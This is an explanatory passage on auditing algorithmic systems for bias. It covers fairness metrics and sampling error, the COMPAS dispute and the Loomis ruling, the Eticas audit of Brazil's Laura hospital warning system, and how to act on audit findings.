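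The ratio is misleading here because most people in both groups get the favourable outcome. Even if the system flagged 1% of one group and 10% of the other, the ratio would be 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91. The rule is more sensitive in hiring, where few applicants succeed. But it doesn't account for who was qualified, so a hiring tool that passes a legally required bias audit may reject qualified candidates from one group more often.

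Galdon Clavell advises inspectors to start with the difference between two groups' rates and their ratio. For flags, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. The checklist also includes three common fairness criteria: demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The table adds the four-fifths rule and predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups.

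| Criterion | What it requires | Result for the fraud system |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 | Pass (0.89) |
| Demographic parity | Equal flag rates | Fail (10% and 20%) |
| Equal opportunity | Equal false negative rates | Pass (40% and 40%) |
| Equalised odds | Equal false negative and false positive rates | Fail (7.4% and 17.9% false positives) |
| Predictive parity | Equal precision | Fail (30% and 15%) |

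The system passes the equal opportunity test, but this does little for claimants. The test suits systems that offer something desirable, such as a loan, because a false negative there means a qualified person is turned away. In a fraud system, it only ensures that cheats in both groups are equally likely to escape. The false positive rate matters most to honest people because it measures how often they are wrongly flagged.

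When a system produces scores, auditors can also test its calibration. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people who score about 0.30 turn out to have the predicted trait. The auditor sorts the scores into bands and compares the average score in each band with the actual rate, separately for each group. If the fraud system gave every flagged claim a score of 0.30, the score would match the actual rate for group A but be double the rate for group B, and a caseworker who relied on it would be too suspicious of group B. This test can mislead if the outcome it uses is poorly chosen. The health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined was well calibrated for cost, which was the wrong target.

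### How much could be chance?

An agency rarely knows the truth about all its claims, so auditors estimate these rates from samples. Suppose an auditor draws 200 honest claimants at random from group B and finds that the system flagged 17.9% of them. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p in a sample of n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is 1.96 × √(0.179 × 0.821 / 200), or about 5 percentage points either way. The true rate is probably between 13% and 23%. A sample of 200 from group A, with 7.4% flagged, has a margin of just under 4 points. The margin for the difference between the groups is larger than either, at about 6 points, but the difference itself is 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 people from each group, the margin for the difference would be about 13 points, and the auditor could not tell whether the system treated the groups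 differently. Halving a margin takes four times as many people.

Fixed thresholds such as four-fifths ignore this uncertainty. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that these thresholds cause false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. Suppose a fair hiring tool selects half of all applicants, regardless of group. In a group of ten, three or fewer will be selected about 17% of the time, so the tool will fail the test with an impact ratio of 0.6 or less. Now suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 41% of another, with 10,000 people in each. The ratio of 0.82 passes, but chance would almost never produce such a gap.

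Disparities are harder to measure when auditors examine combinations of traits, such as older women in group B, because each combination contains fewer people. An auditor who tests 20 subgroups at the 95% level should also expect about one false alarm even if the system is fair. Ferrara proposes different statistical tests for small and large groups, and calculates the smallest disparity that an auditor could detect in a group of a given size. Audit reports should include that figure, because a finding of no disparity means little if the sample was too small to detect a difference of less than 20 percentage points.

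### Fraud that nobody looked for

In practice the agency would probably check only the claims that the system flagged. It would find 300 fraudulent claims but have no record of the 200 that the system missed. Auditors call this problem selective labels. They know the outcome only for cases that someone checked because of the system's decisions.

Selective labels distort some measures more than others. Precision is unaffected because it depends only on flagged claims. If the agency assumed that all unflagged claims were honest, it would calculate false positive rates of 7.2% and 17.5%. These are close to the true rates of 7.4% and 17.9% because fraud is rare. But the agency would also calculate a false negative rate of zero, when the system actually misses 40% of fraud.

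To estimate how much fraud the system missed, an auditor needs to check a random sample of unflagged claims. In group B, 40 of the 1,600 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a sample of 400 would contain about 10 fraudulent claims. From that result, the auditor could estimate that the system missed roughly 20 to 70 fraudulent claims in the group, for a false negative rate between about 25% and 54%. This range is wide but still useful. The sample must be random because caseworkers would tend to pick suspicious claims, which would make the estimate too high. Some of the people checked will be honest, so the agency should keep paying everyone in the sample until the checks are finished.

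Random checks also matter for later versions of the system. If the current version flags only people with irregular incomes, every fraud on record will involve an irregular income. A new version trained on those records would rely on that trait even more, and the agency would never learn about fraud among people with steady jobs.

A random sample is harder to obtain for some systems. A bank cannot observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, but it could approve a few randomly chosen applicants just below its threshold and track whether they repay. A court cannot release defendants at random for an audit. The auditor might instead compare defendants whom lenient judges released with similar defendants whom strict judges detained, but would have to assume that the two groups were otherwise alike.

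### Paired tests

The paired tests that social scientists use to detect discrimination also work on algorithms, and they require no data on outcomes. They suit language models that screen job applicants well, because the auditor can submit thousands of CVs at little cost.

Suppose an auditor makes two copies of each of 500 CVs, identical except for the name, which suggests an applicant from group A on one copy and from group B on the other. The model shortlists both copies of 200 CVs and neither copy of 240. In 40 pairs it shortlists only the copy with the group A name, and in 20 pairs only the one with the group B name. If names made no difference, each of these 60 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the names probably matter. The model shortlists 48% of the group A copies and 44% of the group B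 copies, an impact ratio of 0.92. The paired test detects an effect that the four-fifths rule would miss, because it compares each CV with itself under a different name.

A name can also suggest age or social class, so the auditor should use many names for each group. Language models can give different answers to the same text. Submitting each copy several times lets the auditor separate this noise from the effect of the name.

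A paired test detects only the effect of the trait that the auditor changes. If the fraud system never receives a claimant's group but relies on irregular income, which is more common in group B, changing the group on a test claim will not change the result. The system would pass the paired test and still flag honest people in group B more than twice as often as those in group A.

Ferrara describes a test for such indirect effects. The auditor calculates how much each fact contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict each person's group from these contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the facts contribute differently to decisions about each group. The test can reveal biases that cancel out in the totals, such as when a model favours a group on one fact and penalises it on another. But the test is very strict. A lender that considers income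 would fail it whenever incomes differ between the groups, even if income is a good reason to grant or refuse a loan.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known disagreement about these measures concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's risk score for criminal defendants. In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black people, and it described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, ProPublica got the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. It kept only the pretrial scores and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

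COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted anyone who scored above 4 (medium or high risk) as flagged. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding minor offenses such as traffic tickets. The first three rows below come from adding up the counts ProPublica published.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
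| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. When ProPublica compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and similar later offending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

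The vendor, by then renamed equivant, replied in *Response to ProPublica* that these comparisons led to a false conclusion of racial bias because they ignored base rates, the share of each group that reoffended. It judged COMPAS by whether a given score means the same thing for everyone, and COMPAS did well by that standard. Researchers writing in the Washington Post (2016) noted that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended, and that the two groups had similar rates at every other score too.

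Both sides had correct figures, but they answered different questions. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. If that likelihood differed by race for the same score, the judge would have to interpret the score differently for Black and white defendants. A defendant who would not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, which was much greater for Black defendants.

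### Why the two standards conflict

No adjustment to the score could have satisfied both sides completely. In a group with base rate p, correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of all people, where FNR is the false negative rate. False positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision determines how many false positives there are for each correct flag. Combining these gives

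FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a system that never flags anyone wrongly. If COMPAS had had a precision of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% for both groups in Broward County, the base rates in the table would still have produced false positive rates of about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Much of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in base rates.

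The same conflict arises when calibrated scores are used without a threshold. Suppose two groups have the same average score x among people who reoffend and the same average score y among people who don't. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y. Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The base rates can differ only if prediction is perfect, where x is 1 and y is 0.

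A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants. But it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their race, which may be unlawful, and precision would differ between the groups. The auditor can calculate the downsides of each option and whom it would affect, but it is up to legislators or courts to choose between them.

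Auditors should always check base rates before accepting the vendor's defence, because the conflict does not excuse every disparity. In the fraud example, 5% of claims are fraudulent in both groups, so precision and error rates can both be equal across the groups. The agency could not use that defence, and the auditor should look for a fault in the data or the model.

Auditors should also ask how the base rates were measured. The Broward County figures count arrests, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. Calibration would then mean only that the score predicts arrests equally well across groups. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who raised a similar concern about another risk score, suggesting that bias in the justice system may distort measures of reoffending. Selective labels further complicate measurement,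 because a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail has little chance to reoffend.

ProPublica's data also included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding stands, but it does affect precision. If those rates stay the same, correcting the base rate to 36.2% lowers the overall precision from 61% to about 52%, which means that nearly half of the flagged defendants did not reoffend.

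The scores also fell short of the vendor's standard when men and women were compared, a problem that got less attention than race. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. A judge in Broward County who read the scores the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

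### What the Algorithmic Audit Guide gets wrong about COMPAS

Aránguiz Villagrán's guide uses COMPAS as its main example of why audits are necessary, but several details are wrong, including one about the inputs. The guide lists ethnic origin among the facts that COMPAS considered, along with family composition and education. But race is not one of the 137 questions, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which the guide cites. A paired test that changed only a defendant's race would therefore have found no difference in scores.

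Most of the 137 questions are also used in separate assessments of a person's needs. New York State's version of the reoffending score uses the person's age and arrest history, together with scales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and problems with education and work. Some of these facts can still stand in for race. Northpointe's founder, Tim Brennan, told ProPublica that leaving out items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate.

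The guide's figure of 71% accuracy on 16,000 cases comes from *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012), which examined 16,303 people on probation and reported an AUC of 0.71. As with the sepsis models, AUC measures how well the scores rank people, not the share of predictions that were right. *Machine Bias* first made the mistake of calling the tool "71 percent accurate", and the guide repeated it.

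The study's rearrest rates are more informative. Within two years, police rearrested 16.9% of people with low scores, 32.7% of those with medium scores and 53.8% of those with high scores. The score clearly separates people by risk, but 46% of the high-risk group had no new arrest. Lansing found that predicted and actual rates agreed closely overall. However, the score somewhat underestimated the risk for people aged 16 to 18 and substantially overestimated it for people from their mid-forties onward. A score can thus be well calibrated for a whole population but inaccurate for particular age groups. The study did not compare racial groups, so even a correct reading of the 71% is not evidence for or against the racial bias discussed in the guide.

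Aránguiz Villagrán is also wrong that the press report ended the use of COMPAS. When the article appeared, Wisconsin had already stopped including the scores in reports to sentencing judges while its highest court considered a challenge. Less than two months later, the court allowed judges to use the scores, a ruling that equivant welcomed in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*. Anyone who relies on the guide's account would overestimate what exposure alone can achieve.

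### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis brought the challenge. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee from a traffic officer and to driving a car without the owner's consent. The trial court ordered the report containing his COMPAS scores only after the plea, and the scores rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentence was six years in prison and five under supervision, as the guide states. *Machine Bias* wrongly gives eight and a half years in prison.

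Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not test whether the score was accurate. The score also described groups rather than him as an individual, and it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check his answers and criminal record and dispute the resulting scores, that a judge could weigh the scores alongside individual facts, and that considering sex made the scores more accurate. Aránguiz Villagrán's claim that penalties based on COMPAS clearly violated due process therefore conflicts with the ruling.

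The court's answer on secrecy is weak from an auditor's point of view. Loomis could check whether the report gave the right number of past arrests, but he couldn't check whether the formula gave those arrests too much weight, or calculate an error rate from his own case.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did restrict how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The trial judge said that Loomis would have received exactly the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this.

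Another Wisconsin case suggests that scores can affect sentences. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in jail. After seeing COMPAS scores that rated Zilly a high risk for violence, the judge rejected the plea agreement and imposed two years in prison. ProPublica reports that the judge later cut this to 18 months, saying that this would probably have been the sentence without COMPAS. A judge's later account of what would have happened is not strong evidence. To find out how common such effects are, an auditor would have to compare many sentences from before and after the courts began to receive the scores.

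The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also required every COMPAS report to include a written warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether minority offenders receive scores that are too high. Under the warning, judges must also be told that Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff rather than for sentencing, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population. The warning contains no error rates, so judges cannot learn from it how often the scores are wrong or for which defendants.

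## What did the audit of the Laura hospital warning system do and find?

Laura alerts Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be getting dangerously ill. The consultancy Eticas audited the system, and its full report is the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021). The audit gives error rates for men and women in three age groups, whereas Wisconsin's warning about COMPAS gives none. The report belongs to the same toolkit as the Algorithmic Audit Guide but came out three months earlier, and Eticas followed its own procedure rather than the guide's six stages.

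### How Laura works

According to fAIr LAC's *LAURA*, the system is named after a girl who was born prematurely in Curitiba, in southern Brazil, in 2010 and died after developing sepsis in intensive care. Hospitals began using it in 2016, at first only to detect sepsis. By 2021 it covered some 40 hospitals and clinics and warned of clinical deterioration in general, a decline that can end in death.

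Laura uses each patient's temperature, oxygen saturation, breathing rate, blood glucose and blood pressure from the hospital's records, along with sex, age, room, department and days in hospital. Its model uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The company trained a general model to predict death in hospital, using about 121,000 stays at six hospitals. For each stay, the developers took the 36 hours before the patient died or went home, discarded the last 12, and used five sets of vital signs from the remaining 24.

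The company adapts the system to each hospital. If a hospital has five years of records, the company retrains the model on them; otherwise it installs the general model. After a test period, the hospital's medical staff set the minimum score that counts as high risk. Screens on the wards show high-risk patients in red and intermediate-risk patients in yellow. In the standard description, staff reassess red patients every hour and yellow patients every three hours, but each hospital can set its own intervals.

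### The earlier accuracy study

Before the audit, the main evidence for the model was *A Machine Learning Early Warning System* (Kobylarz, dos Santos and colleagues, 2020). It used data from 121,089 stays at six hospitals to compare six machine learning methods with the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a standard score that staff can calculate from a patient's latest vital signs. Laura's method had an AUC of 0.961, against 0.697 for MEWS, so it ranked a patient who died above one who survived in about 96% of comparisons. When the researchers trained the model on five hospitals and tested it on the sixth, the AUC was still 0.949.

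The comparison somewhat favours the model because MEWS normally takes account of how alert the patient is, which the researchers did not have on record. Five of the seven researchers also worked for the company.

Even a fair comparison could not have shown whether Laura treats groups equally, because Kobylarz and colleagues gave no results by sex or age. The overall AUC can be high even if the model fails for a small group. Suppose the model is right in 98.5% of comparisons for 95% of the patients who died, but does no better than chance for a group that makes up the other 5%. The overall AUC would be 0.95 × 0.985 + 0.05 × 0.5, which is again 0.961. AUC also doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so two groups with the same AUC can have different shares of missed deaths.

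### How the auditors proceeded

The audit had four phases. Eticas first gathered basic information about the system and the organisations involved. It then established how and why the company had built the system, and used a model card to check whether an audit was possible and whether the company would provide what Eticas needed. In the third phase, Eticas and the company agreed on a plan of analysis, dated March 2021. In the last phase, Eticas did the analysis and produced the final report.

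The pandemic limited fieldwork. The audit report cites two online interviews from March 2021, one with the company's technical team and one with its management and care coordinators. Eticas drew nurses' views mainly from a study of one hospital in 2018 and the company's informal user surveys. It reports no interviews with patients.

Eticas hypothesized from the model's inputs and research on similar systems that Laura might work less well for some sex or age groups. Developers of another deterioration score, for example, had changed it to reduce bias against older patients. Since an alert brings a patient extra attention, the auditors considered a missed death more serious than a false alarm and focused on the false negative rate. They also compared precision, the share of flagged patients who died. They treated a group's rate as acceptable if it was between 0.8 and 1.25 times that of a reference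 group.

The company supplied 2,874 records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil whose name the auditors did not learn. Each record contained the patient's sex, age and department, the score, the threshold, the resulting prediction, and whether the patient died or went home. The auditors excluded seven patients under 18, leaving 2,867 adults, of whom 421 died.

### Missed deaths and false alarms

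Laura flagged 398 of the 421 patients who died, for a false negative rate of 5.5%. It also flagged 420 patients who survived, so slightly more than half of its flags were false alarms. The false positive rates below are calculated from the audit's counts. Eticas listed false positive rates as a possible measure but did not report them.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision |
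|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,346 | 235 | 420 | 5.1% | 17.7% | 53.1% |
| Women | 1,521 | 186 | 398 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 44.0% |
| Aged 18–39 | 360 | 32 | 56 | 6.2% | 7.9% | 53.6% |
| Aged 40–59 | 1,002 | 112 | 216 | 5.4% | 12.4% | 49.1% |
| Aged 60 and over | 1,505 | 277 | 546 | 5.4% | 23.1% | 48.0% |

The false negative rates are similar for both sexes and all ages. The largest difference, in a column that Eticas left out, is among patients who survived. Those aged 60 and over were nearly three times as likely to be flagged as those under 40. An unnecessary check does a patient little harm, but Eticas points out that it can take staff away from someone who needs them more. The hospital could use these figures to estimate how much of their time nurses spend on such checks.

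Eticas then divided the patients by sex and age together:

| Group | Deaths | Deaths missed | False negative rate | Flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 28 | 67.9% |
| Women 18–39 | 12 | 1 | 8.3% | 28 | 39.3% |
| Men 40–59 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 102 | 56.9% |
| Women 40–59 | 52 | 4 | 7.7% | 114 | 42.1% |
| Men 60 and over | 155 | 9 | 5.8% | 290 | 50.3% |
| Women 60 and over | 122 | 6 | 4.9% | 256 | 45.3% |

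The audit used men aged 60 and over as the reference group. The false negative rates for the two younger groups of women were 1.43 and 1.32 times the reference rate, both above the upper limit of 1.25. Precision for women under 40 was 0.78 times the reference, just below the lower limit, and precision for men under 40 was 1.35 times the reference, above the upper limit.

### Does Laura underestimate the risk for young women?

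Eticas concluded from these figures that Laura predicts less well for women aged 18 to 39. It recommended warning hospital staff that the system underestimates these women's risk, but the evidence for an underestimate is weak.

The false negative rate of 8.3% is one missed death out of twelve. It would have been 0% with no missed deaths and 17% with two. The result for women aged 40 to 59 is somewhat firmer, with four missed deaths out of 52. Across all patients under 60, Laura missed five of the 64 women who died and three of the 80 men. If sex made no difference, women would still account for at least five of those eight missed deaths about a quarter of the time. The audit therefore gives a reason to collect more data on younger women, but it doesn't establish that Laura misses their deaths more often.

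Eticas also wrongly took the low precision for young women as a sign that the system underestimates their risk. Low precision means that many of the flagged patients survived, which suggests an overestimate, if anything. Laura flagged 28 women and 28 men under 40, and 11 of the women and 19 of the men died.

Nearly all of this gap in precision comes from the groups' different death rates, which were 5.5% for women under 40 and 14% for men of the same age. If Laura had made errors at the same rates for both (a false negative rate of 6.2% and a false positive rate of 7.9%, the averages for that age group), its precision would still have been about 41% for the women and 66% for the men, compared with the actual 39% and 68%. Eticas mentions the women's high survival rate as one of three possible explanations. But its discussion of calibration gives death rates of 14% for young men and 15% for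 young women, which contradicts its own table.

A more accurate warning to staff would be that most flagged women under 40 survive, and that too few women under 40 die to estimate how often Laura fails to flag a patient who dies.

### Scores and the alert threshold

At the audited hospital, patients with a score of 0.069 or higher counted as high risk. Eticas calls this threshold arbitrary because it depends more on how many alerts the team can handle than on where extreme danger begins. A patient with a score of 0.068 is in practically the same condition as one with 0.070, but only the second is flagged. Eticas advises explaining this to the staff.

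If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of t also makes sense only for a hospital that considers a missed death (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. For 0.069, that is about 13.5 times. Kobylarz and colleagues used a ratio of 10 in their study, which would put the threshold at about 0.09. Staff who choose a threshold would probably find such a ratio easier to discuss than a number like 0.069.

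Because the threshold is so low, a flag does not mean that the patient will probably die. Yet the audit report counts every flag as a predicted death and compares the share of patients flagged with the share who died. By that count, Laura predicted death for 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, while 17.4% of men and 12.3% of women died. Eticas describes the predicted rates as double and triple the real ones, but they are 1.8 and 2.1 times as high. If the threshold were 7%, even a perfectly calibrated model would flag more patients than die, so the gap reflects the hospital's caution and cannot establish whether the model overestimates risk.

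The calibration analysis is better suited to that question. Eticas sorted the scores into ten bands and compared each band with the share of its patients who died. Scores and death rates agreed best at the bottom and top of the scale and worst near the middle, where the curves for men and women also differed most. Overall, the scores seemed too high, with a score of 0.05 corresponding to a risk below 5%. For women under 40, the mismatch grew as the scores rose. Eticas recommended better calibration, especially around the threshold. That advice is sound, but the curve for women under 40 can't be precise because it is based on 12 deaths.

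### Staff and personal data

Eticas found the screens clear and the icons consistent, and judged that staff had received the system well, although some of its evidence was less favourable. The company said that doctors did not regularly interact with the screen and that some hospitals used the system less than others. Nobody had studied the system's usability systematically. *Sepsis risk assessment* (2018) compared the six months before and after a private hospital in Curitiba introduced Laura. It found no statistically significant change in the time from the first sign of infection to an antibiotic prescription. The average attendance time that Laura recorded fell from 305 to 280 minutes. Eticas also found that the company did not fully inform all staff about the model's limits, such as its accuracy for different groups.

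Eticas considered the company's privacy policy largely complete and its security measures basic. Users logged in with an email address, a password and a test to block automated access. The system identified patients by bed number instead of name, but a bed number is easy to link to a person, especially for ward staff. Fifteen of the 40 hospitals had an ethics committee that could review the company's research on patient data.

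### The recommendations

Eticas made twelve main recommendations, seven from its study of users and data protection and five from its analysis of the predictions. The first group includes surveying staff at several hospitals, measuring how often they use the system, and checking whether it improves the quality of hospital records. Eticas also advised the company to strengthen logins, record who accesses the data, encrypt it, and make patients harder to identify. It recommended a model card that explains the system's purpose, data, method and errors in plain language, and said patients should also receive this information.

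The second group of recommendations covers the warning about young women and the better calibration. Staff should also learn how accurate the system is for each patient group and that it supports their decisions but doesn't replace them. The remaining recommendation is to monitor groups with few patients and to exclude very small ones, such as minors, from the analysis. Excluding the seven minors is reasonable, but it leaves the audit with no findings about children. About 14% of the stays that Kobylarz and colleagues used were for patients under 18, so other hospitals may well use Laura for children. That use needs a separate audit with enough young patients.

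None of the recommendations has a deadline or a target value. The company could adjust the calibration slightly and say that it had complied.

### What the data could not reveal

The most serious problem with the error rates is that Laura's alerts are supposed to change the outcome. If a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient, the auditors count the alert as a false alarm because the patient survived. Suppose that 5 of the 17 flagged young women who survived would have died without the alert. Laura's alerts would then have been correct for 16 of the 28, or 57%, instead of 39%. Low precision could therefore partly reflect successful treatment, and a group whose patients respond well to treatment would appear to get the worst predictions. Eticas does not discuss this possibility.

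A silent run like the one at Mass General Brigham would avoid the problem, but switching off the alerts in a hospital that already relies on them could lead to deaths. The auditor could instead examine what staff did after each alert and ask independent doctors to judge whether the patient had been in danger. The data for the Laura audit included neither treatments nor alert times, so Eticas couldn't examine how staff responded or check whether the warnings came early enough to be useful.

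Another difficulty is that the audit used death to measure deterioration. If a patient suddenly got worse without an alert, went to intensive care and survived, the audit counted the absence of an alert as a correct prediction. The false negative rate of 5.5% is therefore the share of deaths that Laura missed, although the audit report describes it as the share of deteriorating patients that Laura missed. Laura could have missed a much higher share of all dangerous declines.

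The audit tested for bias only by sex and age. Eticas describes poverty, regional inequality and uneven public health care in Brazil as possible sources of bias, but the records contained nothing on income, ethnicity or place of residence. They did include the patient's department, but Eticas did not compare departments.

The results come from one hospital and may not apply to others, which can have different models and thresholds. Patients there were also older than those in the accuracy study (about 60 on average, compared with 45), and more of them died (14.6%, compared with 5.1%). It is unclear which model the auditors examined, because Eticas says it audited version 1.0, created in 2017, but describes a model trained on data up to 2019. The company behind Laura was also developing a mobile app and extending the system to other hospital tasks, so the audit may have been out of date for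 some users when it appeared.

### Ties between the bank and the company

The company took part voluntarily and was an ally of fAIr LAC, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. It supplied the data and agreed to the plan of analysis. In July 2020, before the audit, the bank approved a US$128,000 grant for a separate project to screen patients and prevent unnecessary emergency visits, listed as *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The bank therefore had an interest in the company's success when it commissioned the audit.

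These ties do not seem to have kept Eticas from criticising the system, and its most prominent finding, about young women, is harsher than the data justify. The ties matter more for what Eticas was able to examine, because a company that supplies the records for its own audit could choose a hospital where the system works well. The audit report does not explain why this hospital was chosen. Still, Eticas published counts detailed enough for readers to recalculate the rates and disagree with its conclusions, which many audits do not allow.

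### What changed afterwards

There is no public record of the company changing anything because of the audit. The Inter-American Development Bank writes that the results informed Laura's team about improvements that could reduce ethical risks, but does not name any. fAIr LAC's page on Laura does not mention the audit.

Two of the company's employees who worked on the accuracy study, Cristian Rocha and Hugo Morales, later became chief executive and medical director of Munai, another Curitiba company. According to Innovations of the World's *MUNAI*, a promotional profile, Munai also sells software that predicts clinical deterioration and reduces hospital deaths by up to 25%. The profile does not mention Laura, and it is unclear whether the two systems share a model, so hospitals that use Munai's software cannot assume that the 2021 audit covers it.

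## What happens once the audit has reported?

After an audit, the organisation that uses the system has to decide what to do about the findings. The Algorithmic Audit Guide gives it three choices: continue with the system, modify part of it, or modify it entirely.

### Keep, change or withdraw

Aránguiz Villagrán does not list withdrawal among these choices, but accepts that some systems are too risky to introduce. The same reasoning applies to a system already in use. If an agency would have refused to launch a system had it known the error rate, the money already spent is not a reason to keep it.

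The right choice depends mostly on where the fault is. In the invented city, the system estimated each family's risk of poverty from three months of wages, but the law set a limit on income over 12 months.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What it would mean in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The system meets every criterion | Not an option, because 32% of the refusals of seasonal workers' families were wrong |
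| Change part | The fault has a known cause that developers can repair | Use 12 months of wages |
| Change entirely | The target or the training data are unsuitable | Retrain the model on local families, with the legal limit as its target |
| Withdraw | No affordable change is enough, or something simpler works better | Add up each family's wages and compare the total with the limit |

The city might do best to withdraw the model. The law already defines who qualifies, so an office with a full year of wage records has little need for a prediction.

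Withdrawing a system can also cause harm. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) describes how the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets. Staff then had more work to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. In the city, switching the system off would make things worse if caseworkers refused more than 19% of eligible families, which is the system's rate.

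### A plan that someone can check

Aránguiz Villagrán suggests several ways to reduce errors and their effects, including constantly reviewing the system's results, having humans make the decisions for one group or for everybody, and being more open about the algorithm. The first two can protect people while developers work on a repair, but they don't fix the fault. Human review may also achieve little, as in the US health care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

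The guide calls for continuous follow-up but doesn't specify who should do it or when a problem counts as solved. A usable plan would give each finding a temporary safeguard, a permanent fix, a responsible official, a deadline and a test. The city's plan for seasonal workers has a safeguard, a fix and a test on a fresh sample, but it lacks a responsible official and a deadline.

The fresh sample can be small. If the true rate of wrong refusals among seasonal workers' families were still at the 10% limit, the probability of finding none in 29 randomly chosen files would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. Finding none in 29 files is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen below the limit. To allow for one wrong refusal, the auditor needs to plan for 46 files from the start.

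The agency should commit to the deadline and the new check before the audit begins, because it has less reason to agree once it has seen bad results. The survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that many auditors work without such a commitment.

### Measuring the damage

Aránguiz Villagrán's guide defines damage as the losses of a system's beneficiaries and of third parties. The auditor first identifies every affected group and describes its features, which can reveal that the system treats people with a shared trait too strictly or too leniently. The auditor then measures what each group lost, but the guide gives no method for this.

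To estimate what the city's wrongly refused families lost, the auditor can start with the unpaid benefit. Suppose the benefit is worth 100 a month and these families had gone without it for three months on average by the end of the pilot. For the estimated 270 families, the loss would be 270 × 3 × 100 = 81,000. Because the estimate of 270 comes from a sample of 300 refusals, the true number of families is probably between 200 and 340, and the loss between 60,000 and 102,000.

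This sum is a minimum. Some families will have borrowed money or fallen behind on rent, which the auditor can learn only by asking them. Relatives may have lent them money, and a food bank that helped them may have had less for others, although neither dealt with the system. Other families may have decided not to apply because their neighbours had been refused, and the agency has no record of them.

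Errors can also spread to other services. If schools used the system's scores to award free meals, a wrongly refused family could lose the meals as well, and the auditor would have to ask the schools for their records.

When a system imposes burdens on people, repaying their money may cover only a small part of their loss. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to create risk profiles for childcare benefit fraud and penalised families on suspicion alone. One mother, Chermaine Leysner, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her allowance going back to 2008. Tens of thousands of people were victims, and many had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities.

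### Compensation and past decisions

The guide's post-audit stage covers repairing the system, but not compensating people or reopening past decisions. An audit cannot undo a missed case of sepsis, but an agency can reverse a wrongful refusal and pay what it owes.

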